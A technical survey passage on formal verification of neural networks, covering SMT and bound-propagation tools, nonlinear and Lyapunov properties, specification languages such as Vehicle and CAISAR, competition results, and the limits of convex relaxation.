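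Control engineers have used both solvers extensively. Li and colleagues cite several projects that tried to prove neural controllers stable or safe by giving an SMT solver the whole loop, including the controller, the physics and the condition to prove. They say these methods scale poorly because they make little use of graphics processors.

### Exact answers and answers up to a tolerance

Z3 can decide polynomial constraints exactly. Its methods work for any Boolean combination of polynomial inequalities, including those that encode a ReLU network with a polynomial property, but their running time can grow doubly exponentially with the number of variables. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) marks verification as decidable for networks with piecewise polynomial activation functions, but not for the wider class that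 includes sigmoid.

No algorithm can decide every formula with sines over the real numbers. dReal avoids this obstacle by answering a slightly different question. The user picks a small tolerance δ, and dReal returns one of two answers:

- "Unsat" means that the query has no solution. This answer is exact, so it proves the property.
- "δ-sat" means that the query has a solution once every inequality is loosened by δ. The original query may or may not have one.

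The property x² > −0.0005 holds for all x between −1 and 1. The counterexample query is x² ≤ −0.0005. With δ = 0.001, the loosened query is x² ≤ 0.0005, which x = 0 satisfies, so dReal may return "δ-sat" even though the property holds. With δ = 0.0001, the loosened query is x² ≤ −0.0004, which has no solution, so dReal must return "unsat".

dReal also works with boxes. It uses interval reasoning to cut away parts of a box that cannot contain a solution, and splits what remains. The main difference from α,β-CROWN lies in how the two tools treat close cases. α,β-CROWN reports a violation only when it has found an actual input that breaks the property, so in a close case it keeps splitting until the time limit. dReal stops, but its answer may leave the question open.

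### Writing the formula into the graph

The specification matrix can hold only linear expressions. To check a nonlinear property with bound propagation, the user writes its formula into the computation graph, so that the graph outputs a number that should be positive. The graph may contain any operation for which the tool has linear lower and upper bounds. For α,β-CROWN, Li and colleagues list products, division, powers, square roots, exponentials, logarithms and trigonometric functions, among others.

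The sine function is an example of these bounds on a smooth curve. Between 0 and π the curve bends downwards, so a chord lies below it and a tangent above it. Between −π and 0 it bends upwards, so the chord lies above it and the tangent below. If a node's range includes both upward and downward bends, the tool uses one tangent above the curve and one below it.

The power-grid benchmark ml4acopf uses this approach. A network receives the demand for electricity and predicts how to run the generators. Further nodes use products, sines and cosines to calculate how far this plan breaks the grid's rules. For example, the power at each junction must balance, and no line may carry more than its limit. The property requires the worst violation to stay within a set limit for all demands near a known case.

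α,β-CROWN can also extend a graph with nodes that compute its derivatives by the chain rule. It then bounds a derivative in the same way as any other output. Users state properties of derivatives through the tool's Python interface.

### Four bounds for a product

A product of two variables needs planes instead of lines. Suppose x lies between l and u, and y lies between m and v. Then x − l and y − m are never negative, so their product isn't either. Multiplying out (x − l)(y − m) ≥ 0 gives the first of the four McCormick inequalities, and the other limits give the rest in the same way:

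> xy ≥ mx + ly − lm
>
> xy ≥ vx + uy − uv
>
> xy ≤ mx + uy − um
>
> xy ≤ vx + ly − lv

If both variables range from −1 to 1, these become

> xy ≥ −x − y − 1 and xy ≥ x + y − 1
>
> xy ≤ −x + y + 1 and xy ≤ x − y + 1

At the centre of the square, the true product is 0, but the inequalities allow any value from −1 to 1. For a square with the same centre and sides half as long, they allow only values from −0.25 to 0.25 there. Halving both sides of a box therefore cuts the maximum error at the centre to a quarter.

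Any weighted average of the two lower bounds is also a valid lower bound, and the weights affect its minimum over the square. The plane −x − y − 1 falls to −3 at the corner (1, 1). The equal average of the two planes is −1 everywhere, which is the exact minimum of xy on the square.

The way a user writes a formula also affects the bounds. If a tool treats x² as a product of two separate variables, the inequalities allow x² to be −1 at x = 0. α,β-CROWN has a separate operation for squares, which can use the fact that a square is never negative.

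A split makes a ReLU node exactly linear by fixing its state, but a product remains nonlinear on every box, however small. Reducing the error at the centre of each box to 0.01 or less by repeated halving requires dividing each side of the square into 16 parts, which makes 256 boxes.

### Splitting nodes that never become linear

In control problems with a few inputs, α,β-CROWN can split the input box until each nonlinear function is nearly straight over its range, but this is infeasible for images, which have too many inputs. Shi and colleagues therefore developed GenBaB, a part of α,β-CROWN that splits the range of a node inside the computation graph, whatever operation follows it. For example, if a sine node's input lies between −2 and 3, GenBaB can create one subproblem with the input below 0.5 and another with the input above it, and the linear bounds are tighter in each.

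The only sensible place to split a ReLU's input range is zero, where the function bends. Splitting the range −1 to 9 at its midpoint, 4, leaves the bend inside the lower part. The midpoint can be a poor choice for other functions too, so GenBaB looks for the split point that leaves the smallest total area between the upper and lower linear bounds. It precomputes these points for many possible ranges and stores them in a table, which took between 49 seconds and 13 minutes per model. To choose which node to split, it estimates how much each possible split would improve the final bound.

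The table below shows how many properties α,β-CROWN proved within 300 seconds per image. Except for the power grid, the properties are robustness queries on small colour photographs. Shi and colleagues had removed the easy ones and those with known counterexamples.

| Network | Properties | No splits | ReLU splits only | GenBaB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sine, 4 layers of 100 nodes | 100 | 4 | – | 60 |
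| GeLU (a smooth relative of ReLU), same size | 100 | 44 | – | 82 |
| Sigmoid, 4 layers of 500 nodes | 100 | 16 | – | 24 |
| LSTM (a recurrent network) | 100 | 9 | – | 14 |
| Vision transformer with 6 attention heads | 92 | 3 | 70 | 72 |
| Power grid (ml4acopf) | 22 | 16 | 21 | 22 |

The power-grid benchmark had a 23rd property, for which an attack found a counterexample. GenBaB settled all the others.

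The models in the last two rows contain ReLU nodes, and the fourth column shows that nearly all of their improvement came from splitting those nodes. The sine network has no ReLU nodes, so its rise from 4 to 60 proved properties is better evidence that splitting other functions helps. Most of that rise came from choosing the right nodes to split. A simpler rule for choosing them, with splits in the middle, led to only 9 proofs. The new rule raised this to 56, and the table of split points added the last 4.

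### Stability inside a region that is not a box

A common nonlinear precondition comes from stability proofs. These proofs use a Lyapunov function V, which works like a measure of energy. V is zero at the equilibrium, the state the controller should reach, and positive everywhere else. If every step lowers V, the system moves towards the equilibrium.

Usually V decreases only in a region around the equilibrium. Engineers describe this region by a limit, V(x) ≤ ρ, and its boundary is generally curved. For a simple example, let the state have two coordinates, let V(x) = x₁² + x₂², and let one step multiply both coordinates by (1 + V(x))/2. Then

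> V after the step = V(x) · (1 + V(x))²/4

which is less than V(x) whenever V(x) is between 0 and 1. Inside the unit circle, the state moves towards the centre, and outside it the state moves away.

The smallest box around this circle is the square from −1 to 1. V does not decrease everywhere in the square. At the corner (1, 1) it rises from 2 to 4.5, so a tool that checks the plain decrease condition over the box reports a failure. Li and colleagues avoid this by turning the precondition into an alternative. With ρ = 0.9, the property for the whole square is

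> V(x) > 0.9 or V decreases

This is true at every point except the equilibrium. The tool can certify the "or" by splitting the box, because both parts hold in the ring where V is between 0.9 and 1. With ρ = 1 there would be no such overlap, and the splitting could continue forever along the circle.

The full condition also requires the next state to stay inside the box, since the tool has checked nothing outside it. If V(x) is below ρ now, it is still below ρ after the step, so the same argument applies to every later step. Verifying a single step therefore proves a claim about all future times, which VNN-LIB cannot state directly.

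For a continuous-time system, V must instead have a negative rate of change. This rate is the dot product of V's gradient and the velocity, and bounding the products in it introduces McCormick errors even if the controller is a plain ReLU network. To ensure that the state cannot leave through a side of the box, the tool also checks that the velocity never points outwards on the part of each side within the region. Each side is itself a box with one coordinate fixed, so this check needs no new technique.

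### The trouble at the equilibrium

V is zero at the equilibrium both before and after the step, so a condition that V strictly decreases fails there. Requiring only that V does not increase hardly helps, because the true change at the equilibrium is zero and even a slight relaxation error makes the bound positive. Splitting does not fix this, since at least one box always contains the equilibrium. α,β-CROWN's Python interface also accepts only strict inequalities for outputs.

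Li and colleagues therefore allow a small tolerance. In one of their examples, the condition is

> V after the step − 0.9 V(x) < 0.000001

Near the equilibrium the left side is almost zero, so a small enough box passes the test. The guarantee is slightly weaker in return, because the condition forces V to decrease only while 0.1 V(x) is larger than the tolerance, or until V is about 0.00001. The proof therefore shows that the state gets very close to the equilibrium and stays there, but not that it converges to it.

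For continuous systems, they leave out a small region V(x) < c₁ around the equilibrium. The property becomes

> V(x) < c₁ or V(x) > c₂ or V decreases fast enough

Together with the check on the sides of the box, this proves that every state with V(x) ≤ c₂ eventually enters the small region and never leaves it. An engineer who needs full convergence can use a separate argument for the small region, such as a linear approximation of the system there.

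dReal runs into the same difficulty. Close enough to the equilibrium, V decreases by less than δ, so the loosened query always has a solution there, and dReal's users also need to leave out a neighbourhood.

The same problem can occur at more than one point. To prove that any two nearby trajectories approach each other, Li and colleagues compare a state x with a state x + δ and require an expression to be negative. As written, their condition includes δ = 0, where the two states are the same and the expression is zero. The strict inequality fails there for every x in the region, so this property also needs a tolerance or a minimum distance between the states.

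### Polynomial constraints as linear queries

Teuber and colleagues instead keep answers exact and reuse verifiers that accept only linear properties. Their main example is a car following another car that drives at constant speed. They start from a proof that certain actions keep the distance between the cars above zero forever. The proof uses a logic for systems that combine computer decisions with continuous motion. Full braking is always allowed, but keeping the speed or choosing another acceleration is allowed only when the current distance and speed meet certain conditions. The verifier must then show that the network always chooses an allowed action.

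Conditions of this kind tend to be polynomial. For example, a car that approaches at relative speed v and brakes at rate B needs a distance of v²/(2B) to match the speed of the car in front. The rules also mix "and" and "or" freely, while off-the-shelf verifiers require linear constraints in a fixed form.

Mosaic breaks a polynomial formula into simple queries and replaces the polynomials with linear approximations that include every real counterexample. If the linear verifier finds no counterexample, the property holds. If it finds a candidate, Mosaic examines the whole region around it in which no ReLU changes state. The network is linear there, so an SMT solver can check the original formula exactly on that region without reasoning about ReLU nodes.

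The toy network from the first section, which outputs y = |x|, illustrates the steps. For x between −1 and 1, the property y² ≤ x² + 0.1 holds because y² = x².

1. On these ranges y² ≤ y and x² ≥ 0, so any counterexample must satisfy y > 0.1. This is a linear query.
2. The linear verifier returns a candidate such as x = 0.5. It is not a real counterexample, because 0.25 is less than 0.35.
3. Around this candidate, the network is y = x for all x from 0 to 1. The original query becomes x² > x² + 0.1, which is impossible, so Mosaic can discard the whole region.
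4. The same happens for negative x, where y = −x, and the proof is complete.

The result needs no tolerance, and Teuber and colleagues describe the method as complete for piecewise linear networks. Mosaic uses a modified form of DPLL(T) because Teuber and colleagues found the classical version would be prohibitively inefficient. In the classical version, each theory check would probably have been a separate network verification problem.

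N³V, a tool that implements Mosaic for ReLU networks, was tested on the car, on a steering problem, and on a vertical collision avoidance system for aircraft. For the aircraft system, it proved safety over an unlimited time horizon in some scenarios. In unsafe scenarios, it produced a complete list of the regions with counterexamples, which an engineer can use to retrain the network or decide where a backup controller should take over.

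### Three benchmarks in the 2026 competition

The 2026 competition included three benchmarks that test these techniques. Each cell in the table gives the number of proofs, then the number of counterexamples. A dash means Ladner and colleagues list no result for the tool.

| Tool | Cruise control (50 instances) | Power grid (69) | Lyapunov stability (80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 34 + 16 | 62 + 6 | 68 + 12 |
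| Vibecheck | 32 + 17 | 60 + 6 | 68 + 12 |
| PyRAT | 32 + 17 | 34 + 6 | 0 + 8 |
| NeuralSAT | – | 45 + 3 | – |
| n2v | 23 + 16 | 13 + 3 | – |
| NNV | 18 + 1 | 16 + 3 | 0 + 9 |

The cruise control benchmark, adaptive_cruise_control_non_linear_2026, exists only in VNN-LIB 2.0, so the tools receive its nonlinear conditions in the query. Five tools proved some of its properties, and three settled at least 49 of the 50 instances. Tools can therefore already handle nonlinear queries in the common format, at least for small systems.

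In its results, α,β-CROWN proved 34 properties, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each found 17 counterexamples. These add up to 51, more than the number of instances, so tools earned points on at least one instance both for proving it and for finding a counterexample, yet none received a penalty. Under the scoring rules, this can happen only if the counterexample missed the output conditions by at most 0.0001. dReal could answer "δ-sat" in close cases like this.

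In the power-grid benchmark, ml4acopf_2024, the nonlinear formulas are part of the network file. SuperSimple, an entrant that computes bounds without splitting, proved 17 of the properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 62. Most of α,β-CROWN's proofs therefore come from branch and bound, together with better tuning. α,β-CROWN left only one of the 69 instances unsolved, with an average time limit of ten minutes per instance.

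The stability benchmark, lsnc_relu, tests whether a controller for a quadrotor satisfies Lyapunov conditions on randomly chosen rings c₁ < V(x) < c₂. It replaces the quadrotor's equations of motion with a small ReLU network trained to approximate them, so ReLU is the only nonlinear function in the model. More tools can therefore be run on the benchmark, but a proof applies only to the approximation, not to the original equations.

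Only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any of these properties, and both settled all 80 instances within time limits that averaged under half a minute. PyRAT solved every ACAS Xu instance but proved none of these properties, although this network has only six inputs and is smaller than the ACAS Xu networks. The rings and the narrow margins near the equilibrium are probably harder for PyRAT than the network itself.

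### Equalities, unbounded ranges and free choices

Li and colleagues write that α,β-CROWN can in principle handle many of the cases that dReal can, and "in a much more scalable fashion". The claim comes from the tool's own developers, but it is plausible given α,β-CROWN's tighter bounds and its use of graphics processors. Neither dReal nor Z3 entered the 2026 competition, so the competition results do not show how their speed compares with α,β-CROWN's. The claim is also limited to "many" cases, and some nonlinear properties remain awkward for α,β-CROWN.

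Linear bound propagation can show that two quantities differ by less than 0.001, but any relaxation error prevents it from proving that they are equal. dReal cannot prove equality either, because it loosens the query by δ, and the loosened query always has a solution. An exact solver like Z3 can, if the formula is polynomial and small enough. In practice, users specify a tolerance instead. For example, physics requires power to balance exactly at a junction, but the power-grid benchmark checks only that the mismatch stays below a limit.

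An equality in the precondition is easier to handle. If it is linear, the user can solve it for one variable and substitute. For a curved surface V(x) = c, the user can write "V(x) < c or V(x) > c or Q", where Q is the requirement. Splitting can prove this if Q holds with some margin on the surface, because Q then also holds at nearby points on either side.

Unbounded ranges are a more basic obstacle, because the McCormick inequalities need finite limits for both variables. The expression x² − 2x + 2 equals (x − 1)² + 1, so it is at least 1 for every real x. Z3 can prove this, but a bound propagation tool needs a box, such as −1,000 to 1,000, and the user has to handle values outside it by hand. dReal's guarantee also requires bounded ranges. Division causes a similar problem inside a box, because a quotient has no finite bounds if the range of its denominator includes zero.

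Some safety conditions also combine "for all" with "there exists", which a verifier's query cannot express. A control barrier function, for example, has to ensure that in every state within the safe region, at least one permitted control action keeps the system safe. Li and colleagues remove the "there exists" in the common case where the effect of the action is linear and the permitted actions form a polytope. The best action is then always at a corner of the polytope, so the graph can compute the maximum over all corners. With ten control inputs, each with its own lower and upper limit, the polytope has 1,024 corners. If the effect is not linear, the best action may lie between the corners, and checking only the corners could reject a valid barrier function.

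## Specification languages above the verifiers

Many of the properties described so far needed manual work before a verifier could accept them. Someone had to negate the property, convert its limits into the network's units, merge networks, or expand a formula into cases. With a specification language, the user writes the property in ordinary logic, and a compiler does this work and produces queries for an existing verifier.

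### Vehicle's language

*Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2024) presents a specification language of the same name. In a specification, users declare each network as a function and apply it like any other. They can write "for all", "there exists", "not" and "if", define helper functions, and feed one network's output into another. They supply the network file only when they run the compiler, so they can use one specification for every retrained version.

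Each tensor's type includes its shape. If a specification refers to the sixth input of a five-input network, the compiler reports the mistake before verification starts. The compiler can still miss mistakes about units. In Vehicle's online tutorial, the type for aircraft data in physical units is an alias for the type for normalised data, so the compiler cannot detect when a user mixes them up. The tutorial's comments give the intruder's distance in metres, although the original property gives it in feet.

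### From a road to two queries

In their main example, Daggitt and colleagues verify a network that keeps a car on a straight road in a crosswind. A sensor measures how far the car is from the centre line, in metres. The network takes the current reading s and the previous reading r, and outputs a change v in the car's sideways velocity. The property is

> for all s and r from −3.25 to 3.25, −1.25 < v + 2s − r < 1.25

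The network expects scaled readings, so the specification applies it to x₀ = (s + 4)/8 and x₁ = (r + 4)/8. The compiler then does the following:

1. It negates the property. A counterexample needs readings in the permitted range with v + 2s − r ≥ 1.25 or v + 2s − r ≤ −1.25.
2. It introduces x₀ and x₁ as variables for the network's inputs and records the two scaling equations.
3. It solves these equations for the user's variables, which gives s = 8x₀ − 4 and r = 8x₁ − 4, and substitutes the results everywhere. The limits on both inputs become 0.09375 and 0.90625.
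4. It splits the "or" into two queries over this box. One asks for v + 16x₀ − 8x₁ ≥ 5.25, the other for v + 16x₀ − 8x₁ ≤ 2.75.

If Marabou finds no solution to either query, the property holds. Both queries relate inputs to an output, so the simplified form of VNN-LIB could not store them.

Vehicle converts any counterexample back into the user's units. The tutorial shows this for the third ACAS Xu property, on one of the three networks that the Reluplex evaluation left out. The reported counterexample falls just outside the permitted inputs, probably because of rounding during the conversion. Its heading is 3.099997 radians, and the precondition requires at least 3.10.

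### Removing the user's variables

An SMT-LIB file can declare any number of variables, so a compiler that targets SMT solvers could keep s and r. VNN-LIB allows only variables that belong to a network. *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries* (Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey, 2024) describes how Vehicle's compiler removes all other variables.

One example specification applies a network to a₀ + a₁ and a₀ − a₁. The compiler solves for the user's variables in terms of the network's inputs, x₀ and x₁, which gives a₀ = (x₀ + x₁)/2 and a₁ = (x₀ − x₁)/2. This can change the shape of the input set. If a₀ and a₁ each lie between 0 and 1, the network's inputs fill a tilted square, so the user writes a box but the verifier receives a polytope. For a bound propagation tool, it would be better to keep a₀ and a₁ as the inputs and compute the sum and difference in an extra first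 layer.

The equations may not determine every variable. For example, if a network's only input is a + b, one equation cannot determine both a and b. The algorithm in the compiler paper then stops with an error. The earlier overview of Vehicle also mentions Fourier–Motzkin elimination, which removes a variable by combining its upper and lower limits, so the tool may accept more of these cases.

The elimination is slow for image networks if the compiler treats every pixel separately, because the time to solve general linear equations grows with the cube of their number. The compiler therefore first tries to solve for a whole tensor at once, and breaks it into rows or single entries only if that fails. It also merges repeated uses of a network on the same input, since a specification that requires f(a) > 0 and f(a) < 1 initially produces two copies of f.

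Daggitt and colleagues report that the compiler turned all ten ACAS Xu properties into 42 queries in 0.47 seconds. The number 42 is also what one gets by expanding the ten counterexample queries mechanically into plain conjunctions:

| ACAS Xu property | Conjunctions for each |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 1 |
| 5, 9 and 10 | 4 |
| 6 | 8 |
| 7 | 2 |
| 8 | 16 |

Vehicle probably does this, even though three conjunctions would be enough for property 8. Compile time for robustness and monotonicity grew linearly as the number of inputs rose from 100 to 6,000. Without the whole-tensor step, compiling robustness queries quickly became impractical.

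The compiler arranges the queries in a tree of "and" and "or" branches, and Vehicle combines the verifier's answers accordingly. The 2024 overview stresses that Vehicle does not enlarge the class of properties that Marabou can verify. If a specification contains a nonlinear constraint, for example, Vehicle shows the user where it arose, which is useful because some specifications run to more than 300 lines.

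### DNNV and CAISAR

DNNV, the front end by Shriver and colleagues, includes DNNP, a specification language embedded in Python. Users can import the code that loaded their training data and write properties with functions such as `Forall`, `Implies`, `And` and `Or`. One of their examples requires that if a network classifies an image as a coat, "pullover" must score at least as high as "sneaker". DNNV then reduces the property to a form that the chosen verifier supports.

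In the compiler paper, Daggitt and colleagues criticise DNNV and CAISAR for relying on templates with parameters to fill in, or for restricting their languages to logic that maps directly onto the verifier. They argue that users therefore cannot freely transform variables before passing them to a network, use quantifiers wherever they want, or apply more than one network. They add that neither tool's compilation algorithm has been published.

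The criticism is partly right for DNNV. In DNNP's image example, the quantified variable is the normalised image, so the user has to convert the valid pixel range by hand. The language has a `Forall`, but DNNV's reduction takes as input a single `Forall` around an implication. However, the extended version of the DNNV paper contains the reduction algorithm with a proof of correctness. DNNF, a falsifier from DNNV's developers, has also handled properties that compare two classifiers.

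CAISAR builds on Why3, a platform for verifying ordinary programs, and uses its language, WhyML. The compiler paper cites only one description of the tool, *CAISAR* (2022). By 2025, Alberti and colleagues were presenting specifications that scale inputs, compare two networks and feed one network into another. Cordeiro and colleagues, who include Daggitt, also say that CAISAR can handle several networks. The compiler paper's criticism is therefore out of date for CAISAR, even though the paper's current version already targets VNN-LIB 2.0.

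CAISAR's graph editing treats the user's variables in the opposite way from Vehicle, by making them the inputs of a new network. Take the property

> g(f(x₁), x₁ + ε) + f(x₀) > 0

CAISAR builds one network with inputs x₀, x₁ and ε that computes the whole left side. A box over the user's variables remains a box, which suits bound propagation, but the verifier has to handle a more complicated network.

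Alberti and colleagues measured this cost on the ten ACAS Xu properties, each for one network. They compared the usual queries, with limits that someone had already normalised, with versions in physical units for which CAISAR built the scaling into the network:

| Verifier | Settled, normalised limits | Settled, scaling in the network |
|---|---|---|
| nnenum | 10 | 7 |
| Marabou | 7 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 6 | 2 |

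nnenum's three failures were crashes from a known bug. Marabou lacked an operation that the new networks contained. Its Python interface could load them but reported false counterexamples for three properties. PyRAT ran out of time. Alberti and colleagues explain that CAISAR handles each input as a separate node, while verifiers work best on large tensors. Scaling need not add much computation, since a compiler could merge it into the first layer's weights. Vehicle avoids the extra computation by leaving the network unchanged and converting the limits.

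In another experiment, CAISAR fed the output of one network into a second. Marabou's Python interface reported the property invalid, and nnenum and PyRAT timed out after an hour. When CAISAR compared the outputs of two networks, every verifier timed out.

### A trained network as part of the specification

Some concepts are too complicated to write as a formula. Nobody can list, pixel by pixel, which images contain a stop sign. In 2022, Xie, Kersting and Neider, in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, proposed training a second network, g, to recognise stop signs and using it in the property for a driving network f:

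> for all images x, if g(x) = yes, then f(x) = decelerate

Xie and colleagues' language, NESAL (Neuro-Symbolic Assertion Language), allows any number of specification networks. To a verifier, this is a property of two networks with the same input, which VNN-LIB 2.0 can also express. Xie and colleagues built a prototype on Marabou and published the code, although Cordeiro and colleagues write that NESAL has no implementation.

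A proof covers exactly the images that g classifies as containing a sign, so it excludes any image in which g misses a faded sign. If g classifies a red balloon as a sign, the specification requires f to brake for the balloon too, and a counterexample may reveal a fault in g instead of f. Two networks trained on the same pictures may also miss the same signs, so Xie and colleagues recommend training g on different data and, preferably, with a different architecture.

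Xie and colleagues trained small networks on German traffic signs, reduced to 16 by 16 pixels, and checked whether f recognised a class whenever g did. The property held for every network, but they believe this was because g never detected the class, which would make the property true whatever f does. A second query, searching for any image on which g detects the class, would reveal this problem.

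Specification networks can also exclude unrealistic inputs. An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its input, and it usually does this well only for inputs similar to its training data. Xie and colleagues required handwritten-digit classifiers to be confident only on images that an autoencoder reproduced closely. The counterexamples then resembled digits, while those for the unrestricted property looked like random noise.

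### A "there exists" inside a "for all"

Vehicle accepts a specification that contains both "for all" and "there exists" if neither is inside the other, because each can then have its own queries. It rejects nested combinations, and CAISAR does not support them directly either. The toy network that computes |x| gives a simple example:

> for all y from 0 to 1, there is an x from −1 to 1 with |x| = y

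An SMT language with quantifiers can state this, and a solver can decide it by quantifier elimination. When x is not negative, |x| = y gives x = y, which works for every y from 0 to 1, so the solver can replace the "there exists" with a condition on y alone. The method always works in principle for ReLU networks with linear constraints, because such a network has finitely many linear pieces, but the formula can grow enormously as the solver removes variables. SMT languages offered nested quantifiers, which bound propagation tools do not, but these were of little practical use for the ACAS Xu networks, on which Z3 and CVC4 had failed even without quantifiers.

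A user can sometimes avoid the nested quantifier by supplying a formula or network h that computes a suitable x for each y. The property then becomes "for all y, |h(y)| = y", which has only one quantifier and holds here for h(y) = y. A proof of the new property also proves the original, but a counterexample may only mean that h was a poor choice. For a control barrier function, the trained controller can serve as h.

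### Probabilities and counts

A network can satisfy dependency fairness by never receiving the sensitive attribute, such as gender. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025) point out in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* that this is not enough to make a system fair. They consider demographic parity, which compares how often each group gets a positive decision. A common rule requires the disadvantaged group's rate to be at least 80% of the advantaged group's. Rates of 30% and 40% would fail, because the ratio is 75%.

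A single verifier query cannot limit the proportion of inputs that violate a property, because it tests only whether a counterexample exists. *Vehicle* (2022), an early paper on the specification language of the same name, notes that another platform, Socrates, let users require that no more than 10% of inputs violate a property.

Besides searching for a counterexample, branch and bound can put limits on the probability that a condition holds. Suppose x is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 1, and a user wants the probability that |x| is at most 0.6. If the range is split into four equal parts, the condition holds throughout the middle two, so the probability is at least 50%. If each outer part is then split in half, the condition fails from 0.75 to 1 and from −1 to −0.75, so the probability is at most 75%. Further splits bring the two limits closer to the true value, 60%.

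Boetius and colleagues use linear bound propagation for these tests and then combine the resulting probabilities. If one group's rate lies between 34% and 36% and the other's between 40% and 42%, the ratio is at least 34/42, or about 81%, and the network passes. The result depends on the assumed input distribution, which the user has to supply.

The method took an average of 21 seconds on a set of ACAS Xu robustness problems, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier tool, SpaceScanner. It also took less than a minute to solve fairness problems that FairSquare could not solve in 15 minutes. FairSquare uses an SMT solver to decide how to divide the input space, so the move to bound propagation clearly made verification faster for this kind of property.

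Quantifiers in SMT can express a small count, such as "there are two different inputs that violate the property", but the logic has no symbol for the probability or volume of a set, so quantifiers would not have been enough to state such properties. Computing the exact proportion of inputs that violate a property is also #P-complete, so it is as hard as counting all the solutions of a Boolean formula.

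### Safety over unlimited time

The car's steering property concerns a single decision, but Daggitt and colleagues use it to prove that the car never leaves the road. The road is 6 metres wide, the wind speed changes by at most 1 per time step, and the sensor is wrong by at most 0.25 metres. In each step, the car moves sideways by its own velocity plus the wind speed. Its next move therefore equals its last one plus v and the change in wind:

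> next position = 2 × current position − previous position + v + change in wind

Suppose the last two positions were within 3 metres of the centre line. Both readings were then within 3.25 metres of it, so the verified property applies and v + 2s − r is between −1.25 and 1.25. Replacing the readings with the true positions adds at most 0.75, and the wind adds at most 1. The total is less than 3, so the next position is also on the road, and the same reasoning applies to every later step.

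The proof assistant Agda checks this induction, while Marabou proves the property of the network. Proofs that use Lyapunov functions, and proofs in the logic that Teuber and colleagues use for car-following, are split in a similar way.

A quantified SMT formula can express that a step keeps the car on the road, but real arithmetic cannot express that the car stays there after any number of steps. Adding integers and recursive functions to the language makes this possible, but no algorithm can then decide every such property, even if each step is piecewise linear. Someone has to find a suitable induction argument, as Daggitt and colleagues did for the car.

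Agda accepts Marabou's result without checking it. Vehicle stores the result with a hash of the network file, a short code that changes if the file does. If an engineer retrains the network, the Agda proof stops working until Marabou has verified the new file. Daggitt and colleagues plan to replace this trust in the verifier with certificates that Agda can check.

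## Properties that can be stated but not proved

A compiler can turn a property into queries that a verifier accepts, but the verifier may still return "unknown" or run out of time. With bound propagation, this usually happens because relaxation error makes the bound too loose to prove a property that is true.

### Errors that grow with width and depth

If a ReLU's input ranges from l below zero to u above zero, its upper line is furthest from the true function at zero, where the gap is

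> −lu/(u − l)

For a range from −w to w, the gap is w/2, so doubling the range doubles the error. A wider input set also makes more nodes unstable, and each one adds its own error.

Depth can make these errors multiply. Take a network that finds the largest of 32 inputs by a knockout tournament, where each match computes max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a). There are five rounds and 31 ReLU nodes. If every input lies between 0 and 1, the output never exceeds 1. In the first round, the upper line gives

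> a + (b − a + 1)/2 = (a + b + 1)/2 ≤ 1.5

In the second round, the tool has to allow for entrants as large as 1.5, so the bound rises to 2.25. Each further round multiplies it by 1.5:

| Rounds | Inputs | True maximum | Proven upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 8 | 1 | 3.38 |
| 5 | 32 | 1 | 7.59 |

If the inputs range only from 0 to 0.1, every bound is a tenth as large. The error disappears at a match where the ranges of a and b don't overlap, for example when a is at most 0.5 and b is at least 0.6, because the node is then stable. Many nodes are stable over a small box around a data point, but few are stable over the whole input domain.

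Bunel and colleagues found that how hard a robustness property of an image classifier is to prove depends on both the permitted change ε and the size of the network, so they built test sets that vary ε on a single network.

### The barrier for relaxing one node at a time

Choosing better lines would not help with the tournament. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, studied methods that enclose each node's function separately in a convex region. For a ReLU with a known input range, the smallest such region is Planet's triangle. Therefore, no such method can beat a linear program that uses the full triangle at every unstable node and computes the nodes' input ranges with linear programs of the same kind. This limit applies to intervals, CROWN and α-CROWN when they are used without splits.

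The linear program also gives 7.59 for the tournament. When all inputs equal 1, every difference b − a is zero, but each triangle still lets its node output half of the upper limit.

The theorem does not establish how loose the linear program is on real networks. Salman and colleagues tested this on image classifiers, using more than 22 CPU-years. Even the best bounds of this kind left most of the gap between the robustness that relaxations could prove and the upper limit found by attacks. The limit does not apply to methods that split into cases or relax several nodes together.

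Many different networks can compute the same function, so the relaxation might be exact for some of them. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2020) proves an approximate version of this. For any continuous function on a box and any tolerance, there is a ReLU network that approximates the function and whose plain interval bounds are within that tolerance of the function's true range on every smaller box.

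Exact bounds are harder to achieve. In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2024), Baader, Müller and colleagues proved that no finite ReLU network computes the larger of two inputs in a way that lets even the triangle relaxation give exact bounds on every box. A network can still have an exact upper bound on one box but not on another. For two inputs between 0 and 1, replacing the computed maximum m with 1 − ReLU(1 − m) caps the output at 1, which leaves the function unchanged on that box and lowers the upper bound from 1.5 to exactly 1. If the inputs range only from 0 to 0.5, the cap has no effect, and the upper bound is 0.75 instead of 0.5.

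Relaxing nodes jointly avoids this obstacle. Let r be the output of ReLU(b − a) in a first-round match. The inequality a + r ≤ 1 holds for all inputs between 0 and 1, and it gives the exact bound immediately. Because this inequality links r to a, no separate enclosure of r can express it. Two components of α,β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN and BICCOS, add inequalities that involve several nodes.

Joint relaxations also have a limit. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) shows that if a relaxation covers only a fixed number of nodes and layers at a time, it cannot bound some networks exactly, even when it uses the best convex region for each group. Adding a polynomial number of suitable ReLU nodes to the network, or dividing the input set into convex pieces, can make a joint relaxation exact. Adding nodes cannot do this for relaxations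 that treat each node separately.

### What branching restores

Bunel and colleagues describe an encoding that shows where the relaxation error comes from. It gives a node with input z and output y a switch δ:

> y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ uδ and y ≤ z − l(1 − δ), with δ = 0 or δ = 1

Setting δ to 0 forces the output to be zero, and setting it to 1 forces the output to equal the input. If δ can be any number from 0 to 1, eliminating it from the inequalities gives exactly Planet's triangle. The triangle's error therefore comes from values of δ strictly between 0 and 1, and splitting on a node rules these out for that node by setting its δ to 0 or 1.

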